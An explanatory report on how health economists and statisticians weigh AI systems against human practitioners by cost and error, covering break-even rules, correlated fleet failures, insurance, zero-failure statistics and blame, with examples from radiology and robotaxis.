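# Comparing AI systems with human practitioners on cost and error

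## What is compared, and how cost and errors are added up

AI systems now read medical scans, renew prescriptions and drive taxis, all work that used to need a trained person. They often cost less per case than the person does, and they work at any hour. They may make more mistakes than the person or fewer, and often make different ones. A hospital or city considering such a system has to decide whether the savings justify the mistakes. Health economists and statisticians compare the two by putting a price on each outcome and adding up the prices. The calculation is short, and most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it.

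### The terms

The *practitioner* is the trained person whose work the AI system does or shares, such as a radiologist, a doctor or a driver. Much of that work consists of yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether somebody is in the road. These judgements can go wrong in two ways. On a scan, a *false negative*, or miss, is a failure to report a tumour that is there, and a *false positive*, or false alarm, is a report of a tumour that is not there. The two rarely do equal harm. A missed tumour keeps growing, whereas a false alarm leads to a *recall*, in which the patient comes back for further tests that find nothing. Similarly, a driver who misses a pedestrian may kill them, while braking for a shadow usually does little harm.

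*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy or harmless cases that it does not flag. In *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*, Dixon, Dattani and colleagues (2026) ran software on one week of chest CT scans from a British hospital to detect lung nodules, small spots that are usually benign but sometimes need follow-up. The software flagged 45 of the 54 scans with a nodule that needed action, a sensitivity of 83.3 percent. It did not flag 154 of the other 189 scans, a specificity of 81.5 percent.

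*Prevalence* is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, and it affects how likely a flag is to be right. Among those scans it was 22 percent, and 45 of the software's 80 flags were right. If the same software, with the same two rates, were used on a population in which only 0.8 percent have the condition, about one flag in 29 would be right, because false alarms from the many healthy people would far outnumber the correct flags.

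*Cost per case* is the total cost of handling one case, including wages or a licence fee, equipment, supervision, and anything the decision leads to, such as further tests or treatment. The nodule software cost £4.00 a scan. The costs that follow from a decision are easier to leave out. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes a comparison in which clinical AI tools suggested more treatment than physicians did, at about three times the cost. If a consultation costs a few dollars but leads to several hundred dollars of unneeded tests, those tests are part of its cost per case.

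*Availability* means the hours a service keeps and the time people wait for it. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports waiting times in one emergency department. Across 19,641 chest X-rays, the AI system took a median of 10.6 seconds, while the radiologist's report arrived after a median of 3.3 hours. Most of that wait was probably time in the queue, since the figure includes overnight delays and backlog. The AI's speed also has no value unless somebody acts on the early result. A cost comparison can include waiting by putting a price on each second, as *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) does for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. With delay priced at zero, it finds that slower "reasoning" models are more economical on hard mathematics questions once a mistake costs more than $0.20.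 It then repeats the comparison with delay priced at human wages of up to $600 an hour.

*Expected cost* is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. A mistake that costs $100,000 and happens once in a thousand cases adds $100 to the expected cost of every case.

Harm to health also needs a price before it can be added to the total. The usual unit is the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. NICE, which judges whether treatments are good value for the British health service, prefers to measure health with a short questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A formula based on the general public's judgements converts the answers into a single score. Ten years at a score of 0.8 make eight QALYs. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained when it appraises medicines and some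 other technologies, but it has not yet extended that range to its other guidance, including guidance on digital products. At that threshold, a missed diagnosis that loses a patient two QALYs adds £50,000 to £70,000 to the total, before the cost of any extra treatment.

### The comparator

An AI system's error rate means little until it is compared with the practitioner's, which is not zero. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, studied 993 CT and MRI scans that trainee radiologists had reported overnight at a large English hospital. Consultants who reviewed the scans the next morning disagreed with 144 of the reports (14.5 percent). In 56 cases (5.6 percent) the difference could have changed the patient's treatment, and 18 of those (1.8 percent of all scans) were major. In most of the 56, the trainee had not mentioned the finding.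 When Dean and colleagues checked the patients' notes two years later, they found no documented harm, which they cautiously attributed to the morning review. A practitioner's error rate is therefore not the same as the service's harm rate. An AI system that took over the night reports would have to match the trainee alone if the hospital kept the morning review, but the trainee and consultant together if it dropped the review.

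The *comparator* is whatever the AI system is compared with, and the choice of comparator can settle the result in advance. Dixon and colleagues also checked the original human reports on their 243 scans and found a wrong or missing recommendation in 24 of them. Specialist chest radiologists made no errors in 46 reports, the hospital's general radiologists made 7 in 80, and the outside radiologists it used made 17 in 116. Zero errors in 46 reports is still compatible with a true error rate of several percent, and the one person who judged all the reports was also a specialist chest radiologist. Software that would be a poor replacement for the specialists might still be a real help to a hospital that relies on outside reports. Dixon and colleagues say that specialists would ideally read every chest scan, but that Britain has too few of them.

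Researchers do not agree on what to compare AI systems with. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* sorts 20 studies of medical AI by the comparator they used. Eight compared the system only with a reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of the truth. Five used specialist physicians, three used non-specialists or nurses, two used standard care and two used expert panels. Studies that use only a reference standard measure the system's error rates but don't show whether a practitioner would have done better.

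The usual advice is to compare an AI system with what would happen without it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* asks for the current standard of care as comparator, and warns that claims of AI outperforming clinicians often come from small studies in which the clinicians lacked earlier scans or clinical information. Regulators have begun to reason this way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether an AI service that renews prescriptions, run by the company Doctronic, should need access to each patient's existing health record. It describes the advantages of access, then compares them with the information American clinicians routinely use to renew prescriptions. If doctors often renew without the full record, requiring the AI system to have it holds the system to a higher standard than the existing service.

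A serious objection to this advice is that almost any system passes where people now get no service at all. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a panel discussing AI screening for eye disease caused by diabetes worried that cheap automated screening in poor areas could create or entrench a lower tier of care. The panel did not reject the comparison, but asked that trial reports explain how their reference standard relates to the care patients would otherwise receive. That seems right, but it leaves open the hard question of whether "otherwise" means this year or after a decade of training more doctors.

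### The break-even rule

With a comparator chosen, the sum for either side has the same form. For one case,

> expected cost = running cost + prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm.

The two error terms are standard. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give them for medical predictions, and Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, uses them for AI systems that check credit documents. Subtract the AI system's expected cost from the practitioner's, add what the extra hours are worth, and the result is a break-even rule. The AI system is preferable when

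> saving per case + value of extra availability

is greater than

> prevalence × loss of sensitivity × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × loss of specificity × cost of a false alarm + any added tail cost.

"Loss" here means the practitioner's rate minus the AI system's, so it is negative, and counts in the system's favour, when the system does better. Tail cost is the cost of very rare failures that are far worse than the typical error. The rule assumes that every miss does the same harm, so a hundred misses do a hundred times as much harm as one. This is a reasonable approximation for ordinary errors.

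The result of this rule depends heavily on prevalence. Liu compared a single AI model checking a document with a team of three copies that split the checks. On three of the four models he tried, the team caught more defects but also raised more false alarms. In Liu's test set, where 37 percent of the checks had a defect to find, the team was worth using once a miss cost between 0.4 and 1.3 times as much as a false alarm, depending on the model. If only 1 percent had a defect and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to cost 22 to 77 times as much.

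### A screening programme

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people for a cancer that 0.8 percent of them have. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Practitioners read each scan for $50, with 80 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity. Either of two AI systems can read it for $6. System A has 80 percent sensitivity and 96 percent specificity, while System B has 70 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity. A false alarm costs $500 and a miss costs $100,000.

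| | Practitioners | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 800 cancers) | 160 | 160 | 240 |
| False alarms (of 99,200 healthy people) | 2,976 | 3,968 | 2,976 |
| All errors | 3,136 | 4,128 | 3,216 |
| Cost of reading | $5.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of misses | $16.0 million | $16.0 million | $24.0 million |
| Cost of false alarms | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
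| Total | $22.5 million | $18.6 million | $26.1 million |

System A makes 992 more errors than the practitioners, all false alarms, but still saves about $3.9 million overall. System B makes only 80 more errors than the practitioners, all misses, but costs $3.6 million more than they do. In the rule's terms, both systems save $44 a case before the extra errors are counted. System A's extra false alarms cost 0.992 × 0.01 × $500, or about $5 a case, and System B's extra misses cost 0.008 × 0.10 × $100,000, or $80 a case.

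Only a large change would reverse the verdict on System A. A false alarm would have to cost more than about $4,400, which is conceivable if each one led to surgery, or specificity would have to fall to about 88 percent. The verdict on System B is less secure. System B becomes the better choice if a miss costs less than $55,000, if fewer than 0.44 percent of the people screened have the cancer, or if its sensitivity rises from 70 to above 74.5 percent. Estimates of what a missed cancer costs could easily be uncertain by a factor of two, and in that case a buyer would need a more precise estimate to decide whether System B is worth buying.

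### A service that never closes

Delay does not matter much in the screening programme, but for other work the hours when a service is available matter more than its price. In another invented example, 1,000 patients need a decision, 400 of them at night or at a weekend. The practitioners work office hours and make a harmful error in 5 percent of cases. Patients who arrive out of hours wait until morning, and the wait alone harms 4 percent of them. That gives 50 harms from errors and 16 from waiting, 66 in all. An AI service that is always available makes a harmful error in 6 percent of cases, so it causes 60 harms, fewer than the practitioners despite its higher error rate.

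The AI system's advantage in this example is small. The practitioners do better if waiting harms fewer than 2.5 percent of those who wait, if fewer than 250 of the patients come out of hours, or if the AI system's error rate rises above 6.6 percent. The example also counts every harm as equally bad, which a real comparison could not do.

Published figures for the harm of waiting seldom fit the case being studied. *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026), from Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), uses a ratio of one extra death for every 72 patients who spend eight to twelve hours in an emergency department before admission. From this it estimates 15,860 such deaths in England in 2025. The ratio is equivalent to 1.4 percent, which is a high rate for deaths alone. But those patients were waiting for a bed on a ward, and a faster diagnosis would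 not have produced one. A comparison should credit an AI service only for the part of the wait that it removes.

The choice of comparator matters here as well. A clinic could keep its practitioners by day and use the AI service only at night. With the same error rates, this would cause 30 harms by day and 24 by night, a total of 54, which is fewer than with either service alone. The clinic could instead pay practitioners to work nights too. If they did as well at night as by day, there would be 50 harms, and the question would be whether four fewer harms per thousand patients justify the wages of a night shift. Dean and colleagues' hospital already had people reading scans all night, and their rate of disagreement with the consultants did not change significantly from hour to hour, so "no service until morning" would be the wrong comparator for a hospital like that.

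### Moving the threshold

A system's sensitivity and specificity depend largely on how its operator sets it up. Most systems that classify scans give each case a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the case counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. If it is so low that the system flags everybody, sensitivity is perfect and specificity is zero.

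Millard and colleagues explain where the threshold should go. Suppose the scores are *calibrated*, so that of all the people with a score of 10 percent, one in ten really has the disease. Then the right threshold is the point at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost, which works out as

> threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

A threshold of 0.1 amounts to accepting nine false alarms for each true case caught. A low threshold makes sense if the treatment is mild, as with statins to prevent heart disease, but it should be higher if a positive result leads to major surgery. With the screening programme's invented costs of $500 for a false alarm and $100,000 for a missed cancer, the threshold is about 0.005, or some 200 false alarms for each cancer caught.

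A large difference between an AI system and a practitioner may therefore be partly a difference in the threshold each uses to call a case positive. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews a study in which the AI system had a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 38 percent on one set of chest X-rays, while the radiologists had 48 and 96 percent. At the prevalence and costs of the invented screening programme, the AI system's errors would cost about $324 a case and the radiologists' about $436, so the AI system would be ahead even before any saving on the price of reading. But it would recall some 62,000 of the 100,000 people, which is more than any clinic could see, and the assumed cost of $500 per false alarm would no longer hold. The radiologists' errors would also cost less than the AI system's if prevalence dropped below about 0.6 percent.

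### Why accuracy alone cannot rank two systems

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. In the chest X-ray comparison, at 0.8 percent prevalence, the radiologists would be about 96 percent accurate and the AI system about 38 percent, though the AI system's errors cost less. In the screening programme, System B is 96.8 percent accurate and System A 95.9 percent, yet System B costs $7.5 million more. A system that clears everyone without checking for cancer has the highest accuracy, 99.2 percent, but misses all 800 cancers.

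*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Accuracy also depends on prevalence, so it is generally meaningless to compare the accuracy of two systems tested on groups of patients with different rates of the disease. This is a practical problem because developers often train and test medical systems on sets with a much higher proportion of sick people than a clinic sees.

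A common alternative is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It covers all thresholds at once, which is a weakness for a buyer because a clinic uses only one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) illustrates this with two models built to predict flight delays, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. Suppose a team sees a million cases a month, 1 percent of them positive, and can review only the 5,000 with the highest scores. The model with the higher AUC catches 562 real cases, and the other catches 603. If the team can review 100,000, the model with the higher AUC catches more, 3,714 against 3,462. The paper offers these numbers as illustrations and concludes that one should not convert a gap in AUC into money. One should instead apply the decision rule actually in use and count the misses and false alarms it produces.

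Two systems can have the same accuracy and the same AUC but differ in how wrong they are. In *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2025) construct two classifiers, each with an accuracy and an AUC of 0.75. Both wrongly flag the same harmless case, but one gives it a 70 percent chance of being positive and the other gives it 80 percent. Cui and colleagues call the second strictly more dangerous. This slightly overstates the difference, because if the operator acts on every score above 50 percent, both classifiers lead to the same action and the same cost. The difference matters when a practitioner double-checks low-confidence answers and accepts high-confidence ones, which is how many hospitals would want to use such a system.

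### Who bears the cost

The break-even rule adds up all costs, whoever pays them. The organisation that decides whether to buy an AI system usually pays only some of them. Economists call its share the *private* cost and the total the *social* cost.

Suppose the operator of System B pays for the readings and the recalls, while patients, their families and other parts of the health service bear the cost of missed cancers. The operator saves $4.4 million, but the extra misses cost the others $8 million. The operator would lose money only if it bore more than 55 percent of the cost of each miss. An operator may also turn down a system that is worth having if it gains nothing from the main benefit, such as less harm to patients while they wait for a night service.

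*Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that people not directly involved in crashes paid about three-quarters of that cost, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and time lost in traffic. Crashes killed an estimated 36,500 people and injured 4.5 million that year, when humans did practically all the driving. KOZE, a local news outlet that ran the announcement, reported that private insurers paid 54 percent of the cost, the victims 23 percent, third parties such as delayed motorists and charities 14 percent, and public funds 9 percent. Adding a value for lost quality of life brings the total to nearly $1.4 trillion. A taxi company that counted only its repairs and legal bills would leave out most of what its crashes cost, whether a person or a computer was driving.

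Some decisions set one group of patients against another. In the United States, donated kidneys are offered to patients in waiting-list order, but nearly 30 percent of recovered kidneys are never transplanted, often because they deteriorate while one patient after another turns them down. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built models to spot such kidneys early, so that they could be offered out of turn to someone who would accept. Offering a hard-to-place kidney in list order risks wasting it, and the paper gives that error a weight of 1. Offering an easily placed kidney out of turn is unfair to the patients at the head of the list, and that error has a weight of β. The kidney is therefore offered in list order if its chance of acceptance within the first 100 offers is at least 1/(1 + β).

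β expresses how much a place in the queue is worth relative to a kidney saved, so no trial can measure it. Pollack and colleagues chose 0.5, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. At that threshold, their strongest model identified 66.7 percent of the hard-to-place kidneys in past records of better-quality kidneys. It would also have sent 1,870 of the 13,612 easily placed kidneys past the patients who were next in line.

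## Why rare catastrophic failures cost more than their share of cases

The last term in the break-even rule is the added cost of *tail harm*, the harm caused by rare failures. The screening example left this term out. Buyers tend to leave it out too, even though it can be the largest item, because a pilot project of a few thousand cases will almost never include such a failure.

### A small share of the harms, most of the cost

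Suppose an AI service causes 60 ordinary harms in every million cases, each costing $100,000. It also causes one $50 million catastrophe in every five million cases. Practitioners doing the same work cause 100 ordinary harms per million cases and no catastrophes. These figures are invented.

| Per million cases | Practitioners | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms | 100 | 60 |
| Catastrophes | 0 | 0.2 |
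| Cost of ordinary harms | $10 million | $6 million |
| Cost of catastrophes | $0 | $10 million |
| Expected cost of harm | $10 million | $16 million |

Catastrophes make up about 0.3 percent of the AI service's harmful events but 62.5 percent of its expected cost. The service harms about 40 percent fewer people than human practitioners do, but its harms cost $6 more per case. It would still be worth buying if it saved more than $6 per case in running costs, and the hypothetical screening systems saved $44.

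The result depends on how much a catastrophe costs and how often it happens, and nobody is likely to know either number well. The practitioners' harms cost less as long as a catastrophe costs more than $20 million, or happens more often than once in 12.5 million cases. The example also generously assumes that the practitioners cause no catastrophes, though a bus driver who falls asleep can kill dozens of people. If the practitioners had a $50 million catastrophe once in about eight million cases, the two services would cost the same.

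The operator would probably not see the problem in its accounts for some time. At a million cases a year, about 82 percent of years pass without a catastrophe, and in each of those years the AI service costs $6 million, compared with $10 million for the practitioners. There is a 37 percent chance of five such years in a row. An operator who judged the service by a typical year would wrongly conclude that it was cheaper than the practitioners.

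### When many units fail together

*Correlated failure* means many units fail together because they share the same software or blind spot. Human practitioners can also fail together, for example because of a bad guideline or an icy road, but their decisions don't all come from the same program.

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $1 million a year. This is true whether the vehicles fail independently or all at once. What changes is the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's losses typically lie from the average:

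> independent failures: $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $1 million
>
> simultaneous failure: $1,000 million × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $32 million

If the failures are independent, a $5 million reserve falls short in about one year in 1,700. If they are simultaneous, there is a $1 billion loss in one year out of 1,000 and no loss in the other 999.

Real fleets fall between the two. If the failures of any two vehicles have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999ρ) times what it would be if failures were independent. A correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, to $3.3 million, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to $10 million. In a large fleet, even a weak common cause adds more to the spread than the independent failures of individual vehicles do.

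In one such failure, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026, and could not move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives a traffic officer's count of at least 100 vehicles. According to Caixin Global (2026), the service had more than 1,000 vehicles in the city, some passengers were stuck on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no injuries. So perhaps a tenth of the city's fleet failed, with little harm per vehicle.

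Stopping is often a sensible precaution for one car in trouble. But a hundred stopped cars can block a city's roads, including for ambulances, so the harm can grow faster than the number of failures. The break-even rule assumes that a hundred misses do a hundred times the harm of one, which is wrong in such cases. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggests that system-wide failures may trouble operators more than isolated accidents do.

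Vehicles can also share a defect without all failing on the same day. In November 2026 the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The two faults involved closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Every car had software that might drive it into a closed lane, although only a few had done so.

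### What an insurer would charge

An insurer's price has three parts:

> premium = expected claims + expenses + risk load.

The *risk load* is what the insurer charges above expected claims and expenses because losses are uncertain. One simple method sets it at a fixed fraction of the standard deviation of losses. The table uses 10 percent for the invented fleet and assumes expenses of $0.2 million. The last column shows a policy that pays at most $100 million per event.

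| | Independent failures | Simultaneous failure | Simultaneous failure, capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $0.1 million |
| Expenses | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Risk load | $0.1 million | $3.2 million | $0.3 million |
| Premium | $1.3 million | $4.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Expected loss outside the policy | about $0 | $0 | $0.9 million |

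Without a cap, correlation more than triples the premium, although expected claims are the same. Even that premium is probably too low, because an insurer that promises to pay $1 billion needs to have about $1 billion available. If its investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that capital at risk, the risk load is $50 million, or fifty times the expected claims.

The insurer can pass part of the risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can hold the fleet's risk alongside unrelated ones, such as earthquakes and storms, so it needs less extra capital to cover it. But reinsurers also cap their losses from any one event, and they have good reason to if many of their clients depend on the same software.

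The cap on coverage makes the riskier fleet cheaper to insure. Its premium is less than half that of the fleet with independent failures because the policy doesn't cover nine-tenths of the expected loss. The operator bears that part, or the victims do if the operator goes bankrupt. A buyer who used the capped premium to measure risk would mistake the private cost for the social cost.

Expected claims are also hard to estimate for a new technology. NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, wants credible data on how often automated vehicles crash, how severely, why, and what repairs cost before its members price automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). More driving will supply most of those data, but insurers will learn little from it about the worst event until it happens. Even then, the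 cost can be unclear. A Claims Journal headline put insured losses from one Microsoft outage in November 2026 at between $100 million and $700 million.

### What a clean record can rule out

An operator with no catastrophes so far will want to cite that record. Statisticians have a shortcut, the *rule of three*, for how much such a record proves. If each case has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe, and the cases are independent, the probability of none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

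If each case independently has probability p of a catastrophic failure, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence limit on p when no failures have been observed. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

If an event never occurs in n cases, its true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The specialist chest radiologists made no errors in 46 reports, so their true error rate could be as high as about 6.5 percent. To show with the same confidence that the hypothetical AI service has a catastrophe less than once in five million cases, its operator would need 15 million cases without one.

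The best-known example of this reasoning is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a case, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

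This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that an estimate accurate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

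*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others based their estimates of billions of miles on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a different method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is fair for small counts, but it does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula above. Kalra and Paddock also say the normal approximation is for cases with more than 30 expected failures.

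Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, very close to the RAND figure, but they had been involved in at least one fatal crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The motorcyclist may well have been at fault, but the average for human drivers also includes deaths that were somebody else's fault. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

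The rule of three also assumes that all n cases test the same system. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, gives a similar figure of about 300 million miles, but warns that it holds only if software updates never introduce a new defect, which he considers unrealistic. Strictly speaking, the count restarts after a major update. But most of the software usually stays the same, so the old miles still provide some evidence, though it is hard to say how much.

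Correlated failure is a more serious problem for the rule. If the 1,000 vehicles in the invented fleet fail independently, three years without a failure amount to 3,000 vehicle-years, and the upper bound on each vehicle's yearly risk is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If one shared fault would stop them all, the same three years are only three trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 percent a year. A bigger fleet does not lower this bound, because all the vehicles are exposed to the same fault at the same time. Lowering it to 0.1 percent by observation alone would take about 3,000 years. For shared faults, operators have to rely on other evidence, such as tests that cut the fleet's connection to its servers to see what the vehicles do.

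### Misses that a human would have avoided

The analysis so far assumes that a harm costs the same whoever causes it. In practice, people seem to react more strongly to a mistake that a human would not have made, and that reaction hurts whoever chose the AI system. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, even though early deployment might save more lives overall.

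In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025), of the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, include this reaction in an expected-cost calculation. They open with the example of Cruise, a robotaxi company that lost its California licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although a study published days earlier had found that its cars crashed less than human ride-hail drivers.

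Their main example is a clinician who uses AI to look for cancer in scans. The numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units of value to the medical facility. A correct all-clear is worth 1, a cancer found is worth 2, a false alarm costs 1 and a missed cancer costs 10. One patient in five has cancer. Without AI, the clinician finds 72.5 percent of the cancers and correctly clears 77.5 percent of the healthy patients. With AI, both figures are 80 percent. The average value per patient is then:

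> without AI: 0.145 × 2 − 0.055 × 10 − 0.18 × 1 + 0.62 × 1 = 0.18
>
> with AI: 0.16 × 2 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.16 × 1 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.40

On outcomes alone, AI more than doubles the value. Lehner and Yeo then look at the patients for whom AI changed the answer. A missed cancer often leads to a case review, and reviewers may conclude that the clinician would have found the tumour herself. The facility may then face a lawsuit, and the clinician may be accused of deferring to a machine. A cancer found because of AI rarely leads to a review, so hardly anyone learns that AI made the difference.

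| What using AI changed | Probability | Chance that anyone notices | Extra value if noticed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a cancer the clinician would have missed | 0.025 | 1% | +5 | +0.001 |
| Missed a cancer the clinician would have found | 0.010 | 80% | −30 | −0.240 |
| Raised a false alarm she would not have raised | 0.070 | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |
| Avoided a false alarm she would have raised | 0.090 | 1% | +5 | +0.005 |

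The contributions add up to −0.248, which lowers the value of using AI from 0.400 to 0.152, below the 0.18 without AI. A manager who bears the blame therefore does better not to use AI, even though it finds two and a half extra cancers for each one it causes the clinician to miss.

Almost all of the effect comes from one row, and small changes to it reverse the result. The manager would prefer AI if the penalty were below about 26 instead of 30, or if people noticed fewer than 71 percent of the misses that AI caused. The manager would also prefer AI if people noticed the cancers found thanks to AI as often as they notice the misses, which would bring the value to about 0.25. The example shows that blame can outweigh better outcomes, but not that it usually does.

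Lehner and Yeo also found, in simulations, that outcomes and blame depended heavily on how the clinician used the AI. When she accepted the AI's answer whenever it was confident and read the remaining scans herself, outcomes were best, with a gain of 0.078 over no AI, but the manager was exposed to the most blame. When she accepted only confident findings of cancer and read everything else herself, the gain fell to 0.066, but the blame almost disappeared because the AI could no longer clear a patient by itself.

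They recommend the second arrangement, but their calculation does not count the clinician's time. In a screening programme where 99 percent of people are healthy, nearly all the savings come from scans that nobody has to read. Requiring a person to read every scan the AI would have cleared gives up most of those savings to avoid a small number of blameworthy misses.

### Whether blame belongs in the total

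A hospital has to count the expected blame because it will pay for it. It is less clear that a health ministry should do the same, since it should care about the social cost. Much of the penalty is a transfer, because damages move money from the hospital to the patient. A total that already includes the patient's injury should not also include the damages. Lawyers' fees and staff time spent on reviews are real costs, but probably a small part of the 30.

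Some of the penalty also comes from *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, once one knows the answer, that it was obvious all along. A reviewer who knows where the tumour is will find it easily on the old scan and may wrongly conclude that the clinician would have seen it. Lehner and Yeo expect this to make AI-caused misses look more common than they are. If a ministry included these reactions in full, people's misjudgement could lead it to reject a system that finds more cancers.

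One better reason for giving such misses some extra weight is that they harm different patients from the ones AI helps. Among 1,000 patients in the example, 25 have a cancer found thanks to AI, and 10 others have one missed because of it. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will weigh each of those 10 misses more heavily than each of the 25 extra detections. Whether to do so is a moral judgement that the calculation cannot settle.

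An error that no human would make is also evidence of a fault that every copy of the system may share. Lehner and Yeo say that nothing about the Cruise crash contradicted the statistics on the cars' relative safety. This is true of the average crash rate, which one crash barely changes, but the crash also revealed that a Cruise car could drive on with a person underneath it, and the company's other cars presumably could too. Because a clean record is such weak evidence about shared faults, it is reasonable to learn a lot from the first one that appears. It would justify an investigation and perhaps a pause, but not a permanent penalty once the operator has fixed the fault.

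### Fixing a defect everywhere at once

Defenders of AI systems reply that shared software also makes faults easier to fix. An update can reach every copy, whereas what one radiologist learns from a missed tumour usually doesn't reach radiologists in other hospitals.

Repairing a defect after its first catastrophe can reverse the comparison at the start of this section. Suppose a single defect causes the $50 million catastrophe, and the operator permanently repairs it after the first occurrence. Over 20 million cases, the AI service would otherwise have four catastrophes on average, and its harms would cost $320 million. With the repair it has at most one, and the expected cost falls to about $169 million, compared with $200 million for the practitioners. The AI service would have the lower expected cost after about 11 million cases.

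The calculation above assumed that the first repair works, which Waymo's record with closed freeway lanes calls into question. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall for much the same fault. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the November recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways. Repeated attempts may still succeed, and a company can update its fleet again much faster than thousands of drivers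 can retrain.

An overnight update to every vehicle can also introduce a new defect into all of them. Trying each update on a few vehicles first reduces this risk but leaves the old defect in the others for longer. Repair helps most with defects that show up in one vehicle at a time, because the operator can fix the other vehicles after the first few incidents. It helps much less with a fault that stops all 1,000 vehicles at once, because the first occurrence already costs $1 billion.

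## Randomised and prospective trials in breast screening

The error terms in the break-even rule are easier to measure in breast screening than in most other medical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in screening mammography and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. Screening suits such trials because every woman has the same kind of X-ray, a mammogram, and the radiologist only has to decide whether to recall her. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened have cancer, but programmes screen enough women to count the cases. In Sweden, researchers can also use cancer registries to find women who were diagnosed with cancer after an all-clear.

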